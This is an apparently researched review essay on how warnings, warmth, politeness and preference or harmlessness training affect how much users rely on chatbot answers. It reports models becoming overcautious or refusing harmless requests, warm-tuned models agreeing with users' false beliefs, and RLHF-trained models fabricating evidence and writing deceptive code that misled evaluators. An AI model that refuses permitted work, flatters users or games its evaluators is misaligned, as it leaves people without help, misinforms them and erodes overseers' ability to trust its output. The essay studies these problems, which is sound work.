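In an experiment with 5,271 Americans, each participant rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings. The other saw labels on 6 of the false headlines saying that fact-checkers disputed them. The labels made those headlines seem less accurate but made all the others seem more accurate, including the 6 false ones without a label.

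Participants who drew this inference were right on average, because 12 of the 18 unlabeled headlines were true, compared with 12 of all 24. The harm came from applying it to the false headlines that fact-checkers had missed. The effect was also small. 1Cademy's *The implied truth effect*, a reader's summary of the study, reports that it was almost a third as large as the effect of the warnings themselves. Pennycook and colleagues describe the warnings' effect as modest.

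They found the effect again when they used a more noticeable "FALSE" label and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Engineers Ireland's *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*, a reprint of a university news story, reports that without warnings, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false stories. When some false stories had warnings, this fell to 16.1% for the labeled ones but rose to 36.2% for the unlabeled ones. When some true stories also had "TRUE" labels, the increase disappeared, as the model had predicted, and even reversed slightly, which the model had not predicted.

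These figures suggest that labels would reduce the sharing of false stories overall only if they covered at least 32% of those stories. This assumes that the effect on unlabeled stories stays the same no matter how many stories have labels. In practice, that effect would probably weaken if labels were rare.

An analysis of 21 studies with a combined 14,133 adults found that warning labels can slow the spread of misinformation even among people who have little trust in fact-checkers, according to the British Psychological Society. This is evidence that warnings work on the headlines that carry them, but it doesn't settle how strongly they affect belief in unlabeled headlines.

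### Would the same thing happen with a chatbot?

Kim and colleagues' experiment partly tested whether expressing doubt about some answers makes the others look more accurate. It added doubt to a random half of the answers. If this had made the other half look more accurate, people should have accepted more of the wrong answers in that half than the control group did. Doubt phrased in general terms made no difference to how often people accepted them, and doubt phrased in the first person may have led people to accept fewer.

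One possible reason is that the warnings came from different sources. A fact-checker who disputes one publisher's headline gives no reason to distrust another's. But when a chatbot says "I'm not sure", the doubt comes from the system that wrote the other answers, and may make people question its ability in general. An implied truth effect may therefore be more likely if a separate tool checks a chatbot's claims and marks only those it finds false. As with headlines, also marking the claims the tool confirms might prevent the effect.

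General disclaimers are different because they apply to every answer. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls them a common way of preventing harm from overreliance, since they may prompt users to check the model's answers. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes appears beside every answer, so it doesn't help users identify the wrong ones. It can only make users warier or persuade them to look for other evidence. Users who check may get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, depending on the evidence they find.

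The same paper warns that users can become desensitized to disclaimers, citing only OpenAI for this. The claim is plausible, since people have little reason to reread a notice that never changes, but the paper's repetition of it adds no independent evidence.

Warnings about particular subjects fall between these cases. A chatbot might advise users to see a doctor when they ask about symptoms, but add nothing when they ask how long rice keeps. The medical warning usually reflects how serious a mistake could be, not how likely the model is to make one. A user might distrust a correct medical answer because of the warning, or take the lack of one as a sign that the answer about rice is safe, much as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* misread the lack of an alarm.

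### Does removing offensive text hide a sign of unreliability?

If offensive text appeared more often in wrong answers than in right ones, readers could reasonably trust an answer less when it contained insults. This could happen because much of language models' training data comes from the web, where abusive rants may be less accurate than calm articles.

Whether filtering hides the cue of an offensive tone depends on whether the model withholds the answer or rewords it. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are right, and 5 of the 100 are offensive, of which 4 are wrong. If the model withholds those 5, 79 of the remaining 95 are right, or 83%, so users have reason to trust its inoffensive answers slightly more. If it learns to give the same 5 answers politely, accuracy stays at 80% and users can no longer spot these mostly wrong answers by their tone.

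Users probably lose little information about accuracy when modern chatbots rewrite offensive answers politely, because these chatbots produce so little offensive text. In a test that used sentence fragments from the web, OpenAI found that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. If a model that is right 80% of the time produced offensive text at GPT-4's rate, and every offensive answer was wrong, its other answers would be right 80.6% of the time. At GPT-3.5's rate, they would be right 85.5% of the time, so losing offensiveness as a cue to errors would matter more. Both figures are upper limits, since some offensive answers would be right.

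Removing offensive answers may have a broader effect on trust, even if those answers are no less accurate than others. People may assume that a chatbot that never offends anyone is well made, and that its developers took as much care over its facts. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* reports a similar concern from Pennycook and colleagues, who warned that marking blatantly false headlines could make subtler misinformation seem more accurate. Removing insults likewise removes an obvious fault but leaves factual mistakes that many users cannot see. Testing this would require an experiment in which people received occasional offensive replies from one chatbot and none from another, then judged the accuracy of the same ordinary answers from both.

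## What does training change in how a model sounds and how often it is right?

Most of the experiments on users fixed in advance how often the chatbot was right. Developers cannot change a model's manner separately in this way, because the training that shapes how it sounds can also change what it says. Post-training tends to make models slightly more accurate on exam questions, but it also makes them overconfident. In some experiments it has made wrong answers more common or harder to spot.

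### How preference training works

A large part of post-training relies on preferences between answers. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. A model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater chooses the better one. The rater is usually a person but can be another model.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices by giving each answer a score.
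3. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual formula for the second step. R is the score, x is the request, and y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected answers:

loss = −log σ(R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r))

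The function σ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater would choose the first answer. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training reduces the average loss by giving higher scores to the kinds of answer that raters chose. The formula has no term for accuracy, so accuracy raises the score only to the extent that raters notice and reward it.

Suppose raters compare answers about how long cooked rice keeps, without looking anything up. They choose the more courteous answer 60% of the time when both contain the same facts, and the correct answer over a wrong one 55% of the time when both are equally courteous. To match these choices, the reward model has to add about 0.41 points for courtesy and 0.20 for correctness (the natural logarithms of 60/40 and 55/45). A courteous wrong answer then scores higher than a blunt correct one, and training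 the assistant against this reward model makes it more likely to give the courteous wrong answer. If the raters checked the facts and chose the correct answer 90% of the time, correctness would add about 2.2 points, more than enough to outweigh courtesy.

Preference training favors style over accuracy mainly where raters can't easily check the facts. Developers can avoid part of the problem by using a program to check answers, such as the result of a calculation, and rewarding the correct ones.

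### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Raters can also judge answers by different standards. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used preferences to make models both more helpful and less harmful. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, explains that the researchers collected the helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. For the helpfulness data, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. For the harmlessness data, they wrote prompts likely to provoke harmful responses, then chose the more harmless of two responses.

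The company could therefore train some models on helpfulness data alone and others on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. The models trained on both were much more harmless. Comparing the two kinds of model on the same factual questions is the most direct way to find out whether the harmlessness data also changes their accuracy.

Bai and colleagues found that their training improved performance on almost all the standard language tests they used, so making a model more polite and careful doesn't have to make it less accurate.

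### What raters notice

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how much raters' preferences depend on factual accuracy. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of 900 texts, mostly written by models, while a different group marked their errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score the most, much more than factual errors did. Training on such scores would discourage a model from declining to answer more than from answering wrongly.

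The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write either authoritatively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". These instructions might change how many mistakes the models made, so the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. Judged against these checks, the crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer.

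Quality scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Better answers may also sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that an assertive tone raised the scores. But the crowdworkers' errors in judging facts suggest that tone partly raised them. The researchers' own checks are also imperfect, because the researchers knew what they were testing.

Hosking and colleagues give preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. Meta's Llama 2, which had gone through RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models when raters thought their answers were equally good. The models also differed in other ways, so RLHF may not be the reason. Llama 2 did not always answer boldly, however. When asked how to make sloe gin, it warned that making it at home might be illegal and that some recipes might contain toxic ingredients, then suggested buying an alternative.

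### Confidence before and after training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave an early comparison of a large model's calibration before and after post-training. It used the probabilities that GPT-4 computed for each option on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards, or from less than one percentage point to about seven.

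GPT-4's average exam scores were about the same before and after RLHF, but its scores improved considerably on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The training also made GPT-4's computed confidence a worse guide to whether it was right.

More recent models have the same problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families before and after post-training. It also tested whether the chat format, which labels each message as the user's or the assistant's, caused the problem. The table gives averages across the six models, calculated from the paper's results.

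| Version | Accuracy on MMLU | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 68.1% | 0.06 |
| After post-training, without the chat format | 71.8% | 0.19 |
| After post-training, with the chat format | 72.9% | 0.22 |

Most of the overconfidence came from post-training. The chat format added a little more, which the researchers traced to an "ownership bias". They showed the models each possible answer to a question, either as the assistant's reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

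This finding seems to conflict with sycophancy, since a sycophantic model should be more confident in the user's answer. The two may arise in different situations, because a user who says "I think it's London" invites agreement, while a request for a confidence rating calls for a judgment. The experiment also used only multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how confident these models sound in ordinary conversation.

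### Rewards for sounding sure

Leng and colleagues examined reward models as a possible cause of overconfidence. They took pairs of answers that raters had compared and added a random confidence level to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high or from 0 to 3 for low. In one test, the two answers were identical except for this number. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, even when raters had rejected the answer.

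A rejected answer isn't always false, since raters may have disliked its style or length. But the added numbers were random, so a reward model should not have favored high numbers on both good and bad answers. An assistant trained with such a reward model gets a higher score for claiming to be sure.

The researchers also tested two models on common-sense questions before and after preference training. The models stated a wide range of confidence levels before the training, but mostly high ones afterwards. People rely much less on answers that express doubt, so training that removes expressions of doubt could increase overreliance even if the model makes no more mistakes.

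### Training models to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether changing a model's tone also changes its accuracy. They trained five models to sound warmer: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, rather than preference training.

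The examples came from 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), prints the instructions, which also told GPT-4o to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", validate feelings and offer reassurance. When asked after the training whether vegetarian foods in shops commonly contain hidden meat, one warm model began, "I'm so glad you reached out with this question", and went on to suggest that many do.

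The researchers then gave each original model and its warm version the same questions. Warm models made more mistakes on all four sets.

| Questions | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 |
| General trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, after allowing for differences between models and tasks. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so this was a large change, about 60% more errors on average. The paper's summary gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four sets of questions.

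The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, while admiration or deference towards the model reduced the gap to 5.24 points. When the user stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

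### Was warmth the cause?

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Fine-tuning in general therefore did not cause the warm models' extra errors.

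Other explanations also fit the results poorly. Warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates, so a developer who ran only these tests would have missed most of the problem.

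The cause may still be narrower than warmth in general. Reassuring people and validating their feelings can lead a model to tell them what they want to hear, while a greeting or a friendly phrase may not. The researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten replies by hand, so some could also have lost important details. When they instructed models to be warm without training them, accuracy fell less and not as consistently.

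The experiment measured only models, so it doesn't show whether users believed the extra mistakes. But it complements the quiz experiment by Yazan and colleagues, which measured whether people agreed with a warm chatbot. Suppose warmth raises the number of wrong answers from 15 to 22 in every 100, and the share of them a user accepts from half to two-thirds. The user would then accept about twice as many wrong answers, roughly 15 instead of 7 or 8. This is only an illustration, because the effect on users is uncertain and the two experiments used different questions.

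The five models are now old, and companies may use training that balances warmth and accuracy better. But current models still give in to users. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which all 15 models abandoned accurate climate answers after users challenged them. The result doesn't show that warmth was the reason.

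### Wrong answers that are harder to catch

Preference training can also make a model's wrong answers harder for people to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from small models before and after preference training. In a reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, with the model's answer and argument to help them. In a programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run it and write their own tests.

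The researchers used three kinds of reward. For the reading task, one reward model predicted people's judgments of similar arguments, and another predicted which of two chatbot replies users would generally prefer. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because the students also relied mostly on simple tests.

The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved far more of their wrong answers. The last two columns of the table are inferred from the reported changes in approval and error rates, assuming accuracy stayed the same.

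| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Change in wrong answers approved, per 100 answers | Change in right answers approved, per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% to 65.1% | +11 | −5 |
| Reading, general user preferences | 46.7% to 70.2% | +8 | +1 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% to 47.9% | +14 | 0 |

For example, with the reward based on general user preferences, evaluators approved 9.4 more of every 100 answers and misjudged 7.4 more. Half the sum of these figures gives the increase in wrong answers approved, 8.4, and half the difference gives the increase in right answers approved, 1. A two-point change in the model's accuracy would alter each result by only one point. In all three cases, evaluators approved many more wrong answers but hardly any more right ones, so they had become both readier to approve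 answers and worse at telling right from wrong.

In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. In the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the students' own tests despite being wrong. These changes misled evaluators more than politeness did. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct instead, the models misled evaluators far less often.

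The percentages come from small 2023 models and evaluators working under time limits, so they are a poor guide to how often people miss mistakes today. The result is more useful for showing that ordinary preference training can produce this effect without anyone intending it, which the paper calls "unintended sophistry".

### From declining to guessing

Training can also affect how often a model declines to answer. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that early models often avoided questions, while larger and more heavily trained ones gave plausible but wrong answers much more often. People checking the answers frequently missed mistakes on difficult questions. Because the later models were both larger and more heavily trained, the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from post-training.

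Ordinary tests encourage guessing too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites a point by Kalai and colleagues that most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average if it guesses and zero if it declines to answer. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore end up with models that guess.

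Leading models now differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. The firm published the figures below in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
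| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. It is easy to misread as the share of all responses that are wrong. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 15 wrong and declines 15, its hallucination rate is 50%, but only 15% of its responses are wrong. A model that gets 95 right, gets 4 wrong and declines 1 has a rate of 80%, even though it makes far fewer mistakes.

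A low rate doesn't prove that a model is good at recognizing what it doesn't know, either, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The rate doesn't measure how many of the declined questions a model could have answered correctly, or how confident its wrong answers sounded. The figures also come from models running at different levels of effort, and they don't show which part of each company's training made the difference. But the results for the two Gemini models show that a leading model doesn't have to guess whenever it lacks an answer.

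### Partial answers instead of refusals

OpenAI used to train its models mostly to either answer a request in full or refuse it, depending on how dangerous the request seemed. This works badly when the same question could come from a student or from someone planning harm. In 2025, the company introduced a different approach with GPT-5, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, which focuses on the safety of the response instead of the request. Training penalizes unsafe content, with larger penalties for more serious harm, and otherwise rewards the model for being as helpful as it safely can.

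The model may therefore answer in general terms, leave out dangerous details or suggest something safer. Users will probably prefer this to a flat refusal, but they may not realize that something is missing, as with the vague answers that Zheng and colleagues tested.

### Can training reward honest doubt?

Leng and colleagues tried to correct the reward for overconfidence directly. In one of their methods, the model states its confidence, s, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward model scores the answer without seeing this number, giving r, and the training then adjusts the score by comparing it with the recent average, m:

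adjusted reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Stating high confidence raises the model's reward only when the answer scores above average. If the average score is 1, an answer that scores 2 receives a reward of 2.8 when the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 when it states 10%. An answer that scores 0 receives −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 10%.

This method, and a second one that retrained the reward model, improved calibration across six sets of questions without a general loss of accuracy. On mathematics problems, for example, the second method reduced one Llama model's calibration error by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary preference training. But the researchers tested only small models, and their method uses the reward model's score as a substitute for correctness. If the reward model gives high scores to courteous or assertive wrong answers, the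 assistant will learn to be confident in them.

Where developers know the right answers, they can use a more direct reward based on the Brier score, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend for testing calibration. The score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, its average penalty is 0.21 when it states 30% confidence and 0.57 when it states 90%. Stating 30% gives the lowest possible average penalty. Rewarding only right answers does not train the model to state its confidence accurately.

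In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review research on training models to express uncertainty and conclude that this training reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. They add that training a model to say "I don't know" can make it withhold answers it knows, while training it only on correct answers encourages it to guess.

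Outsiders have little chance of checking how well companies manage this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the published reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of tests, but none reported calibration, which OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 in 2023.

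## Can harmlessness training worsen misplaced reliance?

In principle it can, but nobody seems to have shown that it does. A literature search found no experiment that compared how much people rely on the same model with and without harmlessness training. The argument therefore has to combine separate lines of evidence for four premises:

1. Harmlessness training changes how a model comes across.
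2. The change makes people accept more of its answers.
3. Acceptance rises for wrong answers as much as for right ones.
4. The model's accuracy does not rise enough to make up for it.

### How the training changes a model's manner

There is good evidence that harmlessness training changes what a model refuses and how harmful its replies are. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), researchers added safety examples to the data used to teach small models to follow instructions, and the models' responses became less harmful. With too many safety examples, the models became overcautious. On harmless requests that only looked dangerous, people often preferred the replies of a model trained without safety examples.

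The change isn't automatic, however. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four small models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and found almost no net change in how toxic the models' text was. The data may explain this, because the answers raters chose were only somewhat less toxic than the ones they rejected (5.7% were highly toxic, compared with 8.6%).

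It is less clear whether harmlessness training also makes a model sound kinder or more confident. Anthropic believes that training a narrow behavior often has broad effects on a model's character. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith discuss a model trained always to recommend professional help when users raise emotional topics. They worry that it might come to put protecting itself ahead of the user's needs in general. They present this as the company's current understanding and give no data for it.

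Some safety methods train a model's character directly. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes training a model on short statements from personality questionnaires instead of on refusals. The statements don't explicitly mention harm. If such a method works, it changes a model's manner and its safety together.

### Whether people accept more answers

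The second premise is the weakest. In the experiment by Nahar's team, refusals did not make the remaining answers seem more accurate. In the one by Zheng's team, refusals made chatbots seem less ethical. Warmth increased agreement with wrong answers in one quiz, while politeness reduced it in another. Confident wording has larger effects, but harmlessness training might well make a model sound less sure. Nobody seems to have tested whether people trust a chatbot's facts more because it never offends them.

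*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* adds a little indirect evidence. On safety-related prompts, a general-purpose reward model usually scored the safety-trained models' replies higher. People may therefore like these replies better, but they could prefer a reply without believing it, and the prompts were not ordinary factual questions.

If users do accept more answers, they probably accept more wrong ones too, as the warmth quiz by Yazan's team suggests. The premise is also stronger than the argument needs, because users can accept more mistakes than before even if their acceptance of right answers rises by more.

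### Counting accepted errors

Whether users end up accepting more mistakes depends on both the model and the user:

accepted errors = error rate × chance that a wrong answer is accepted

Suppose that before harmlessness training, 20% of a model's answers are wrong and users accept half of those. After training, only 15% are wrong, but users accept 70% of them. Acceptance of right answers, also shown in the table, rises from 70% to 85%. All the figures are invented.

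| Per 100 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20 | 15 |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 50% | 70% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 10.5 |
| Right answers | 80 | 85 |
| Share of right answers accepted | 70% | 85% |
| Right answers accepted | 56 | 72.25 |

Although the model has become more accurate, users accept slightly more mistakes, 10.5 instead of 10. The lower error rate alone would have reduced accepted mistakes to 7.5, but users' greater readiness to accept the model's answers adds 3.

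The two effects cancel out when users accept two-thirds of the wrong answers. Warmth had an effect of about that size in the quiz by Yazan's team, so the example's scale is plausible. However, that estimate was imprecise and concerned warmth rather than harmlessness training.

A higher acceptance rate for wrong answers doesn't always mean that a model's manner has become more persuasive. Suppose a model gives 20 wrong answers and users accept 10 of them. If harmlessness training removes only 5 obvious mistakes that users would have rejected anyway, users are no worse off, because they still accept the same 10 wrong answers. But those 10 are now out of 15, so the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 67%.

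### Are users worse off overall?

Users may not be worse off overall, because in the example they also accept about 16 more right answers. They lose overall only if the harm from accepting a wrong answer is more than about 32 times the benefit of accepting a right one. That ratio is implausible for a pub quiz, but it may be plausible for a question about leftover rice, where a right answer saves a bowl of rice and a wrong one can cause food poisoning. The share of accepted answers that are wrong also falls, from 15% to 13%.

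But by one simple measure, users do become less selective. Before the training, they accepted right answers 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and afterwards the gap is only 15 points. In signal detection terms, however, their sensitivity (d′) barely changes, from 0.52 to 0.51, while their criterion (c) falls from −0.26 to −0.78, which means they have mainly become more willing to accept answers.

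This readiness to accept answers does more harm on subjects where the model is weak. Suppose half the model's answers on an obscure topic are wrong, both before and after the training, and users keep the same habits when they ask about it. Of every 100 answers, they now accept 10 more wrong ones (35 instead of 25) but only 7.5 more right ones (42.5 instead of 35).

### Does harmlessness training make models more accurate?

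Studies conflict on this, and few separate harmlessness training from the rest of post-training. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025) come close in *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*. They tuned four small models on three kinds of data, one kind at a time. The harmlessness data was about 27,000 question-and-answer pairs labeled safe.

They then tested the models on the misconception questions in TruthfulQA. The score multiplies the share of answers that are truthful by the share that are informative, both judged by another model, so a model can't do well by declining every question.

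| Model | Before tuning | Helpfulness data only | Harmlessness data only | Honesty data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 40.7 | 40.7 | 80.2 | 63.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.8 | 78.6 | 81.3 | 85.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 72.1 | 75.8 | 77.7 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 75.9 | 79.1 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Training on harmlessness data raised every model's score. Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek gained about 6 points, but training on helpfulness data alone produced half to two-thirds of that gain. Much of the gain may therefore come from practice at answering questions, regardless of what the examples teach about harm.

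The Llama result is much larger and harder to believe. Harmlessness data nearly doubled the score, while helpfulness data left it unchanged. Harmlessness data even did better than the honesty data, which came from TruthfulQA itself. After the harmlessness tuning, a judge also preferred the model's replies for helpfulness in 82% of comparisons, up from 37%, so its answers seem to have improved in general.

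*When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026), a later paper by the same team, reports a similar jump for Llama, from 39.6 to 76.9, and again gains of about 6 points for the other three models. It used the same datasets and a similar design, so it adds little independent support.

Li and colleagues trained four models on Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, and the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA fell by an average of a quarter. Most of the drop came in the first stage of training, when the models learned to imitate the answers that raters had chosen. Because the two kinds of data were combined, the result doesn't show which one caused the drop. The researchers suspect that the helpfulness data made the models agree with users too readily, which is how they explain a large rise in agreement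 with stereotypes.

The same models got better at recognizing immoral acts. Before the training, they missed 57% of the wrongful acts described to them, and afterwards they missed about 40%. So, at least in small, old models, training can improve moral judgment while making factual answers worse, and a user who took better moral judgment as a sign of more accurate answers would be mistaken.

Larger models have mostly done better, including GPT-4 and those Bai and colleagues trained. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* found no loss of general performance from adding safety examples. Truthfulness and harmlessness may still conflict somewhat inside the models. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) found that editing a small Llama model to be more truthful also made it easier to talk into harmful replies.

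This evidence does not show whether harmlessness training changes calibration. Li's team and Kashyap's team did not measure calibration, and the known rise in overconfidence appears in comparisons of models before and after post-training as a whole, which do not isolate the effect of harmlessness training.

### The missing comparison

At least one company has the models needed for a direct test. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. Its developers removed safety-related questions and refusals from the training examples, then used a reward model to train it to answer every request. Showing people its answers to ordinary factual questions alongside those of the normal GPT-4o would test the question much more directly than any of the experiments on warmth or politeness. The comparison would still be imperfect, because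 a model trained to answer everything may also have learned to guess when it doesn't know.

OpenAI asked people to compare models when it introduced its newer safety training, which teaches models to give partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* reports that reviewers saw anonymized responses side by side, rated each one's safety from 0 to 3, and ranked them for helpfulness and balance. These judgments can show whether people approve of a response, but not whether they would believe it if it were wrong.

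Automated tests can also seem to measure reliance when they don't. *WildSEEK* (2026), a set of tests for models that answer people's questions, has a category called "overreliance" that checks whether responses giving guidance include suitable disclaimers and suggest seeing a professional. The longer rice answer would probably score better than "Ten days", although its medical advice might make the mistake more convincing. Scoring answers this way assumes that disclaimers reduce overreliance, which is part of what needs testing.

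### Is harmlessness training to blame?

Companies rarely train a model for harmlessness alone, so users who trust a polite chatbot too much may be reacting to some other part of its training. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* announced a 2025 version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. That version covered the reasons for refusing requests and called for a "warm, empathetic, and helpful" style by default. *SpecEval* (2025) likewise describes OpenAI's document as mixing explicit safety constraints with more subjective traits, such as expressing empathy.

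The warmth experiments are weak evidence about harmlessness training, because a model's warmth can change without its refusals changing. The warm models that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained made more mistakes but refused harmful requests about as often as before. If warmth makes people accept mistakes, a developer can reduce it and keep the refusals. But users still encounter the combined results of all the training, so this distinction changes who or what is responsible for overreliance without making it less likely.

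Refusals might also make people trust a chatbot less, which would reverse the argument. Suppose refusals in the earlier example annoyed users and cut their acceptance of all answers by a tenth instead of raising it. Users would accept 45% of the 15 wrong answers and 63% of the 85 right ones, or about 7 wrong answers instead of 10 and about 54 right answers instead of 56. Harmlessness training would then reduce overreliance but cause some underreliance. The dislike of refusals that Zheng's team found makes this possible, although the results from Nahar's team count against it.

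Safety training might instead reduce misplaced reliance, because it can teach a model to express uncertainty. A developer who counts confident but wrong medical advice as a harm has a reason to train for this. The experiments by Kim's team and Steyvers's team suggest that it could help users.

Hedging prevents misplaced reliance only if it appears where the model is likely to be wrong. Safety training could easily teach a model to be cautious about dangerous subjects instead. It would then hedge a correct answer about the dose of a common painkiller but state flatly, and wrongly, that cooked rice keeps for ten days.

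### What the developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published aims that, if met, would make overreliance less likely. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution addresses reliance more explicitly. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know something, and should not convey more or less confidence than it has. They also want Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude.

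Askell and Carlsmith consider reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. People depend on good doctors and encyclopedias without checking everything, and someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. Askell and Carlsmith want a world in which "human trust in AIs is suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted", which is close to what researchers call calibrated trust.

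In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith also list unnecessary warnings and refusals as faults. They say that Claude need not explain why it declines part of a task but should make clear that it is holding something back. This requirement rules out the vague partial answers in Zheng's experiment.

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec and organized it around five values, including "honesty and transparency" and "human agency" (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty covers being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Another value, care, includes doing work that people can rely on.

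OpenAI also wants the model to approach questions objectively by default. Users can ask it to argue for one side, but it should not adopt a view merely because they seem to want to hear it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes warnings against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that decides privately what people really want. The model should instead point out consequences the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

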